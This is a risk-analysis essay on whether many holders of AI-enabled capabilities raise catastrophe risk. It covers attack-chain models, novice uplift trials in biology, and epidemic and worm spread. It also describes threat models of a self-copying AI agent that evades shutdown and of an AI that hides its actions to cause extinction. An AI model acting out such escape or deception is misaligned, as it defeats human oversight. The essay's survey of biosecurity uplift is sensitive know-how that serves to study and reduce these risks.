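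The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2001 would include that year's anthrax letters, which Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have sent. If there had been 180,000 holders ever since that year, one attack in 4.7 million holder-years would give a best estimate of 0.2 per million and an upper limit of about one per million.

These limits are far too low if most of the authors were never holders. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70, largely because he assumed that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. Fifty holders would have accumulated 950 holder-years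 between 2008 and 2026. With no attacks in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent a year, or about 3,000 per million. So if almost nobody can make such a weapon, the lack of attacks isn't evidence that almost nobody wants to.

Even a long record among trained scientists would be weak evidence about newcomers who rely on AI, or about what anyone will do when the act becomes easy. The difficulty of the work stops some people who want to cause harm. During a project that takes many months, an angry person may calm down, lose interest or tell someone about the plan, whereas a suicidal pilot needs only a few minutes to act. If AI agents cut those months to a few days, more people would finish while they still wanted to cause harm.

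## From intent to a successful attack

Someone who wants to cause mass harm and has the patience to try can still fail at many points. Analysts often describe an attack as a chain of steps: forming a plan, getting what it requires, doing the technical work and carrying it out. If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of success at each step.

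Suppose an attack takes six steps and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If AI raises the chance at three of the steps to 50 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.5^3 × 0.1^3, or 125 in a million. So a fivefold improvement at half the steps makes success 125 times as likely. If a thousand people try once each, the expected number of successes rises from 0.001 to 0.125.

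To account for the difficulty of the chain in the many-holders argument, an analyst can either count everybody who might try and give each a tiny chance of success, or count only the people who could finish (the holders, properly speaking) and give each a much higher chance. Multiplying a small number of holders by a tiny success rate would count the same obstacles twice.

### Why long chains favour strong actors

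In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson modeled such chains to find out whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few actors with a lot.

Each actor in the model has some amount of power, which stands for things like money, skill and staff. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for very strong ones. Power itself follows a power law, so each time power rises by some factor, the number of actors who have that much falls by a fixed factor. If s(x) is the chance that an actor with power x passes one step, and there are k steps, the expected number of successes at that level of power is proportional to

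x^(−α) × s(x)^k

where α sets how quickly actors thin out as power rises. The first part favours the weak, because there are so many of them. The second favours the strong, and it does so more heavily as k grows.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers. Everybody tries once, and the entries are expected successes.

| Actors | Chance at each step | 2 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
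| 1,000,000 weak | 10% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 middling | 50% | 2,500 | 156 | 2.4 |
| 100 strong | 95% | 90 | 74 | 54 |

If an attack takes 12 steps, a hundred strong actors account for nearly all the successes, even alongside a million weak ones. If it takes only two, the weak actors account for about four-fifths. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that if a biological attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, but that weaker actors could quickly become the more likely attackers as the number of steps fell.

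That result reflects only ability, and strong actors may also be less willing to try, as most states seem to be. If the strong actors in the table were a hundred times less likely than the weak to try, they would fall slightly behind the weak even with six steps.

The simple product also assumes one try at each step, but people who fail can often try again. With ten independent tries at each step, the chance of passing a 10 per cent step is 65 per cent, and the chance of passing all six is nearly 8 per cent instead of one in a million. Real tries are rarely independent, since someone who failed for lack of skill will probably fail the same way next time. But an adviser who can work out what went wrong makes the next try more likely to succeed, so troubleshooting may be among the most dangerous kinds of help an AI model can give.

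The steps are also not independent, since the same people tend to have the skill, the equipment and the materials. If one person in ten could pass every step and everybody else failed at all of them, the success rate at each step would still be 10 per cent, but one attempt in ten would succeed overall, rather than the one in a million that multiplying the rates would give.

### One step much harder than the rest

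When steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. A chain with five steps at 50 per cent and one at about one in 31,000 also has an overall chance of one in a million. Perfect help with the five easy steps raises that chance only to 32 in a million. In the chain with six equal steps, perfect help with five would raise it to one in ten.

Montague, who gave Olvera the lower estimate of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes, thinks biology has a step like this. His paper *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* argues that the hard part is establishing that a newly designed organism would spread outside a laboratory. Whether it would depends mostly on its surroundings, which are vastly more complicated than the organism, so nobody can calculate the answer from the design. Developers would have to test, learn and redesign many times, which would be very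 expensive and have a good chance of attracting attention. They lack data about the real world, and in his view no amount of intelligence, human or artificial, can make up for that.

If he is right, lone attackers and small groups are out of the running. States could afford the work but mostly have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideological organisations of middling size, such as Aum Shinrikyo. (Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says put most of the danger on the numerous weak actors. Their own summary says nearly the reverse, except for short chains.)

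Montague judges, without having measured it, that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. His argument also covers only new organisms. He thinks known ones are less dangerous because doctors already understand them, but they could still do great harm. He also expects anyone who skipped the testing to fail. He is probably right about any one attacker, but the many-holders argument is about the chance that at least one succeeds. If many people tried, a failure rate of 99.99 per cent would have very different consequences from one of 99.9999999 per cent, and he gives no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

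Another sceptic, the blogger almauroni, disagrees with Montague about which step is hardest, but agrees that a chatbot wouldn't get anyone past it. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he goes through a five-step list from 2005 by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg. He grants that an AI model with no safeguards could help with the middle three steps, but thinks the first and last would remain big obstacles.

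### Better odds or fewer steps

AI can improve an attacker's odds at a step or remove the step by doing the work itself. Removing steps matters more in Sandberg and Nelson's model, because a shorter chain is what lets weak actors overtake strong ones. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, kept the number of steps the same with and without AI, on the grounds that no AI tool could yet replace a step reliably. That was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer is for attacks that take place entirely on computers. When Kimi K3 completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, the person running it had few steps left to pass, and another attempt cost little. Biological attacks still include steps that somebody must do by hand.

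Walsh's calculation shows how much can depend on the difference between planning an attack and carrying it out. In an early experiment, OpenAI had 100 people write answers to five tasks, roughly one for each step of a biological attack. Half could use a chatbot as well as the internet, and experts scored the answers from 0 to 10. Neither this experiment nor a similar one by RAND found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date.

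Walsh treated the scores as chances of success, multiplied them along the chain and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected deaths came to 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which is 3.4 times as many. An average gain of about 28 per cent at each of the five steps is enough to produce that increase, because 1.28^5 is about 3.4. So gains too small to detect clearly at any single step could still compound into a large one. But a score of 7 out of 10 for a written plan doesn't mean that the writer would succeed 70 per cent of the time, and Walsh explicitly distinguishes developing a plan from executing it.

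Better planning can raise the overall chance of a successful attack only to the extent that bad planning was lowering it. If 80 per cent of would-be attackers could already make a workable plan, perfect planning advice would increase the number of successes by a quarter at most. Even that increase may not occur if those who plan badly would also fail in the laboratory. It is therefore more important to measure whether AI helps novices with laboratory work.

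### What trials with novices found

Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results, and the main reason seems to be that one took place at a desk and the other in a laboratory.

The desk trial had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave them problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had several leading AI models from 2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

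The comparison with experts may make the novices look better than they are, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten people did the written tasks. But these limitations do not easily account for a fourfold difference. The models often did better on their own than novices did with their help, so the novices' involvement was making the results worse. Someone who let the model do the work might gain more than these participants did. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

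Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

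The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. A gap that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. Participants with AI also got further through the intermediate stages of nearly every task, even where they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

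If a gain of 1.4 times applied separately to each of six steps, an attacker would be about eight times as likely to succeed. The gains in the trial don't seem to have multiplied like that, probably because nearly everyone got stuck on the same hard tasks, with or without AI. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a gain of 1.3 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often made mistakes on a task requiring detailed analysis of genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

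The trial was too small to settle much, because so few people finished. The designers had expected about 19 per cent to complete the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The success rates are also too high as estimates of what a novice could do alone, because the trial left out some of the work in a real project, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But the trial may understate how much AI can help, because 40 per cent of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

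The two trials are reasonably consistent. By mid-2025, AI helped novices a great deal with finding information and working through problems, but only a little, if at all, with laboratory work. Neither trial can show how much of that gap the models of late 2026 have closed.

### From uplift to expected harm

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, has also tried to work out what a positive result would mean. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Its model has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and the number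 of people who would then die. Righetti estimates these separately for biologists with doctorates, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

He then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps people draw up satisfactory attack plans. The results assume that nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Without this AI help | With it |
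|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median for expected deaths | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The median wait for such an epidemic would be about 460 years if the yearly chance stayed at 0.15 per cent, and about 70 years if it stayed at 1 per cent. Most of these epidemics would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold, since Righetti's central figure is 2.5 million deaths.

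In this model, the number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newcomers would be less inclined to try. He puts the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, close to the 0.2 per million that the 2001 anthrax letters would imply for Sotos's authors. For other science and engineering graduates he puts it at 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 with AI. Amodei assumes the opposite, that trained biologists are the least likely to want a plague. If all 981,000 people tried at the biologists' rate, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

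Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the least certain inputs matter most. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance without AI help runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a factor of 70. The range for the number of able people spans a factor of about 18, and the range for how often an attack takes off spans a factor of 4. If the uncertainties are independent, the share who would try must account for most of the rest, a factor of about 17. Better trials would narrow the range for the number of able people but not the range for the share who would try. For expected deaths, the widest range is for the size of the epidemic, from 100,000 deaths to 10 million.

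The trial in Boston doesn't show that AI has reached Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points, but it doesn't quite rule that out. At the upper end of the trial's confidence interval, completion with AI would be about 17 per cent, nearly 11 points higher than in the group without it. But the threshold is for a harder job than the trial's simplified tasks, so AI would have to help more to produce a ten-point gain on that job than in the trial.

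### Lone actors, groups and states

Righetti's 1 per cent leaves out states and larger groups. That's a sensible way to keep a model manageable, but it becomes a problem if everyone does it. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies and their advisers focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and her co-author is the Nelson of the chain model. They say this focus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined", along with chemical weapons and explosives, which involve different steps and so need different tests.

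For now, the chain model supports the view that most of the risk comes from well-resourced groups. When a project is long and hard, the few actors with money, staff and time should account for most of the successes. An AI model that improves every step a little may help an organised group more than a novice who gets stuck on the third step. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view, that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced people outside governments, because many of them would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. That could be true, but only once an attack takes few steps. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon AI will reduce the number of steps.

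Terrorists have so far used AI in more ordinary ways. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, whose fighters use chatbots to improve their explosives, has also made AI part of its daily operations. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that police called a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Building a home-made bomb takes few steps, and people could already do it without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That seems right for bombs and propaganda, but it is weak evidence about projects that almost nobody can complete today. If AI removed the last hard step from one of those projects, the change could be sudden.

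In October 2026, Juelich and three co-authors examined an earlier stage, the decisions that put a dangerous model in an attacker's hands. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* describes how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Such predictions are unusual in writing about terrorism, where forecasts tend to be vague, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is. Nobody can fully score them until an attack has taken place, and a single attack would be little evidence of how often others would succeed.

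## How much damage one actor can do

A successful attack can kill five people or five million. How many successful attacks it would take to cause a catastrophe depends mainly on whether the harm spreads by itself beyond the people the attacker reaches.

A bomb, a gun or a hijacked aircraft harms only the people within its reach, so an attacker needs more weapons, helpers or time to harm more people. Harms that copy themselves, such as a contagious disease or a computer worm, can keep spreading without the attacker adding any of these. Joy worried about engineered organisms for this reason.

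### Damage that needs many successes

If each of Bostrom's "very easy nukes" killed a million people, about 1,200 attacks would have to succeed to reach his threshold. For a weapon like this, the chance of at least one success, 1 − e^(−Npy), is therefore not the chance of reaching that threshold.

If many independent actors each have a small chance of success, the number of successes follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k successes is

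e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The table compares the chance of at least one success with the chance of at least a hundred. The first row could describe 10,000 holders over a century, each with a yearly chance of one in a million.

| Expected successes | At least one | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | About 1 in 10^158 |
| 10 | 99.995% | About 1 in 10^62 |
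| 50 | Practically 100% | About 1 in 3 billion |
| 80 | Practically 100% | 2% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 51% |
| 120 | Practically 100% | 97% |

A hundred successful attacks are practically impossible unless the expected number is fairly close to a hundred. So a world could be almost certain to lose at least one city and still have almost no chance of losing a hundred.

If 10 successful attacks are expected and each succeeds or fails independently, there is almost no chance of a hundred. That changes if the attacks share a source of uncertainty. Suppose the expected number is 10 only because there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero. The chance of at least one success then falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of a hundred rises to 1 per cent. A shared cause, such as a recipe that spreads online or a wave of imitation, could also make a long series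 of attacks more likely.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* does not need the Poisson distribution, because Sotos assumes that the first use ends civilisation. That assumption is plausible for an individual or a small group only if the harm spreads on its own.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune.

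If R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last. One initial case leads to R more, then R², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R). That is two cases at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. An attacker who wants to double the damage has to double the number of initial cases, so the damage from even a somewhat contagious weapon depends on the attacker's resources.

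If R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the last until the disease starts running out of people to infect. The total number of infections then depends far more on the size of the population than on the size of the attack. At R = 2, starting with 1,000 cases instead of one gives the outbreak a head start of about ten rounds, but the final number of infections is nearly the same. An outbreak that starts with a single case can still die out by chance. At R = 2, this happens about 20 per cent of the time in the simplest model, and more often for diseases in which a few people cause most of the infections.

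The final-size equation gives the share of the population, z, that eventually catches the disease. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* has a short derivation. In a population of N people, zN become infected, and each passes on R infections on average, counting those that reach people who have already had the disease. That makes RzN transmissions, or Rz per person. If they fall on people at random, the number that each person receives follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, so

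z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

No simple formula solves this equation for z, but repeated substitution does. With R = 2 and a first guess of z = 1, the right-hand side gives 0.86. Putting each result back in gives 0.82, then 0.81, and the values settle at 0.80.

| R | Share eventually infected | Share that must be immune to stop growth | Share of infected who would have to die to reach Bostrom's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
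| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 16% |

The share of people infected ends up larger than the share needed for herd immunity because many people are still infectious when the epidemic stops growing, and they go on infecting others. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) puts the largest possible gap at about 30 per cent of the population, which is roughly the gap at R = 2.

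A global disaster of this kind requires an R above 1, but that is far from sufficient. When R is just above 1, an epidemic reaches only a small part of the population. Covid-19 had an R well above 1 and reached most of the world, but it killed around 1 per cent or fewer of the people it infected, so its death toll was far below Bostrom's threshold.

### Four kinds of self-propagating harm

The same reasoning applies loosely to anything that copies itself, but what it copies itself into and what stops it vary a lot.

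| Harm | Where it copies itself | What removes targets | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | People | Immunity | People avoid one another |
| Computer worm | Computers with certain flaws | Patching and disconnection | Differences between systems |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly people, animals, plants and soil | Perhaps very little | Fewer usable nutrients |
| Self-copying AI | Machines able to run it | Owners who shut it down | Cost and scarcity of chips |

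**Pandemics.** The final-size equation assumes that people don't change their behavior as others die. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, tested that assumption on Covid-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. Models in which transmission fell as deaths rose fitted the data better in at least 18 of the 20 places. In all 20 places, the model with constant transmission gave a higher estimate of the share of people eventually infected, by a median of 3 percentage points. They also proved that, for a given initial R, reducing transmission in response to deaths can never increase the share eventually infected.

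The infected shares in the table are therefore upper limits for a population that starts without immunity. A deadlier disease would presumably frighten people more, so the equation might overestimate its spread by much more than 3 points. But people can only react to a danger they know about, and HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

**Computer worms.** *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) studies NotPetya, then the most damaging cyberattack on record. Russian military intelligence released the worm in June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It got in through software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, then spread through the Ukrainian branches of multinational companies to the rest of their networks. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had no way of unlocking the victims' files.

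NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and cost it about $300 million. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported losses of $1.8 billion in total. By a conservative estimate, those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, about four times as much. These losses fell mostly on customers with few alternative suppliers, and they found no significant effect on the customers' own customers.

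The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion, so halving it for a single year would have taken some 4,000 such attacks, and Bostrom's threshold requires a fall of that size lasting more than ten years. That summer, the insurance market Lloyd's and the risk modelling firm Cyence published an extreme scenario in which an attack on a cloud service cost $121 billion, according to Fortune (2017). It would have taken about 330 attacks of that size to halve world output for a year. These sums may understate the danger, because a worm that kept electricity and water off for months would kill people, and the total harm would no longer be a simple sum of separate losses.

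Patching gives computers something like immunity, but it gave only partial protection against NotPetya. Microsoft had already fixed the main flaw, but many companies had put off the update because they feared it would disrupt their software. Once inside an unpatched computer, the worm could steal passwords and use them to enter patched ones. Separation worked better for the advertising company WPP, which lost only about $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated. A worm can have a very high R inside one company's network and a low R between companies. The final-size equation leaves out this difference because it assumes that everybody mixes with everybody.

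Software diversity should also help, since a worm written for one system often fails on another. Sotos suspects that this protects software less than it protects living things, because designed programs vary less than evolved organisms. But people can wipe and reinstall a computer. Maersk reinstalled its computers in ten days, and meanwhile moved about 80 per cent of its usual volume by working manually.

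**Mirror bacteria.** Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because every part would have to flip at once.

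Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants would probably fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. The researchers could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the 38 signatories were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror life themselves.

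A mirror bacterium's main natural handicap would be food, since it could use fewer of the nutrients that living things produce. Adamala and colleagues thought that enough nutrients without handedness exist for it to grow anyway. They expected antibiotics and resistant crops to protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The final-size equation would be a poor guide to mirror bacteria because it assumes that survivors become immune and that the disease runs out of hosts, whereas these bacteria might provoke little immunity and could keep growing outside any host.

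The danger of mirror life comes almost entirely from its ability to reproduce. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on making them for drugs and research. They thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so no one can make it today.

With mirror life, the first holder might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warned that even a small initial population could spread widely, and that containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. They listed three reasons somebody might go ahead: rejecting the scientific warnings, believing that the risks are controllable, or mistaking mirror life for a controllable weapon. All three involve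 misjudgement, and only the third requires any wish to do harm. Their warning rests on analysis rather than observation, because nobody can test how a mirror bacterium would fare in the wild without risking its spread.

**Self-copying AI.** An AI agent that could obtain new machines and install copies of itself on them would also have a reproduction number, which is the average number of new working copies each copy sets up before someone shuts it down.

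Computing power limits how far an AI agent that copies itself could spread. A worm can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, but the smallest version of Amazon's Ergo needs a server with eight data-centre chips. Most of the weakly defended companies that an agent could break into don't own one, and owners of expensive chips tend to notice when someone else is using them. The agent could rent servers instead, but if a server cost $25 an hour, each copy would have to earn or steal $600 a day to keep running, and $1,200 to pay for a second copy as well.

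This limit weakens as similar abilities fit on cheaper hardware, because agents can then spread to ordinary home computers as well as specialised servers. Copies of an AI agent could also change tactics when defenders responded, which a biological virus can do only through mutation and a conventional computer worm can hardly do at all. Copying alone does little harm, so the maximum damage depends on the agents' other abilities as well as on R.

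### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

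They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible causes of human extinction. They thought that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The hardest part of killing everyone with a pathogen would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but huge quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could.

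The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought someone might plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but said that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

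The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that an AI system that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could set people against one another, or take as long as it liked to kill the remaining survivors. This is a fair answer to the objection that the last survivors would be hard to reach, but it assumes that the system has already overcome the obstacles to taking control.

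For the many-holders argument, the most important feature of the RAND study is that its threshold is extinction, which is vastly harder to cause than the death of 15 per cent of people. A war that used every nuclear warhead could easily pass Bostrom's threshold without reaching RAND's. A catastrophe on Bostrom's scale also doesn't need to meet RAND's fourth requirement, because nobody would have to hunt down survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND still foresaw considerable devastation if someone programmed an AI to cause it and gave the AI access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

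### Has one person's power to kill grown?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more general sceptical argument in 2012 and has since updated it for AI. Like RAND's, it rests on the need for human helpers. *Myth of the Lone Villain*, on his blog The Technium, claims that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The weapons experts he asked said that one person could kill several hundred, whether with old methods such as fire or with new ones such as drones. He found no case of a single person killing more than hundreds.

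Kelly suspects that the same holds for teams when deaths are divided by the number of people involved. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 150 people per hijacker, and fewer if the planners are included. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or at most about three per employee. His reasons are that killing many people at once is complicated and takes cooperation, and that the more people a project needs, the more of them will refuse or resist.

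Deaths per team member is a strange measure of danger, because a large team that destroys a city does as much harm as a small one that does the same. A team also counts as one holder in the many-holders argument. Kelly's explanation is better than his statistic, but it implies that the past is a poor guide to AI, because AI could replace many of the helpers who might have refused. He accepts that this may become possible, but answers that society could use the same AI systems to identify and block the attackers.

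The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical for a different reason. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in technology say small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking, but he had not seen anyone present a data series showing this trend for any of them.

Hanson's post also quotes a 2018 attempt by Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the chain model, to find a trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory, and it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend for small actors. A commenter objected that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. The objection is even stronger for AI models,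 which are expensive to train but cheap to copy.

There is a little evidence on the other side. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017) wrote in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that a single attacker or small group can cause more destruction than ever before, because technology makes each weapon more powerful. That gives a reason to expect a trend but does not measure one. The Incidental Economist's *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* describes mass shootings in the United States becoming more frequent and deadlier overall. But the worst of them, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed about 60 people, which is well within Kelly's range.

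Hanson's demand is reasonable. For weapons that depend on the attacker's resources, the flat trend is good evidence that lone attackers will keep killing dozens or hundreds of people at a time, which is far too few for a catastrophe unless there are millions of attacks.

The trend is much weaker evidence about self-propagating harm, because hardly any of the attacks it is based on involved anything that spread. If progress slowly raised the R of what small actors could release from 0.2 to 0.9, the average outbreak from a single case would grow only from 1.25 cases to ten. Soon after R passed 1, the damage could jump by many orders of magnitude. A flat record also can't rule out a moderate risk of such a jump. If there had been a 1 per cent chance every year that a small actor would set off a self-propagating disaster, the chance of seeing none in 50 years would be about 60 per cent. If the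 yearly chance had been 10 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 200, so the record is evidence against the most alarming estimates.

The few self-propagating cases also look different from those on Kelly's list. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread much faster than he intended and disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. In 2000 a student in Manila wrote the ILOVEYOU worm, which caused damage that many estimates put in the billions of dollars. Neither worm is known to have killed anyone, so they don't contradict Kelly's claim about killing, but in each case one person did harm on a scale that had little to do with his resources.

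Biology has one case with a large death toll. Sotos cites research on a worldwide influenza outbreak that began in 1977 and probably came from a strain preserved in a laboratory. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. Presumably an institution was responsible rather than a lone person, and there is no sign that anyone meant to start a pandemic.

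## Accidents among many developers and deployers

Any holder of powerful AI can have an accident, including those with no motive to carry out an attack, so even well-intentioned holders add to the risk of catastrophe. If the 1977 influenza outbreak came from a laboratory, for example, the people who worked there helped cause hundreds of thousands of deaths without wishing anyone harm.

Suppose there are a million holders, and one of them wants to cause a catastrophe and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. If each of the others has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one by accident that year, the chance of an accidental catastrophe is about 10 per cent, twice the risk from the attacker. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, it is only 0.1 per cent. The comparison therefore depends on the accident rate per holder, which is very hard to measure when it is so small. Biosafety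 researchers have probably come closest to measuring such a rate.

### Laboratory-years

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and estimated how often an accident in such work on influenza would start a pandemic. It gave the estimate per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory working for one year.

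American laboratories at the second-highest safety level reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. The true rate was probably higher, because the 2,044 included laboratories at other safety levels. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the infection rate by that range gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

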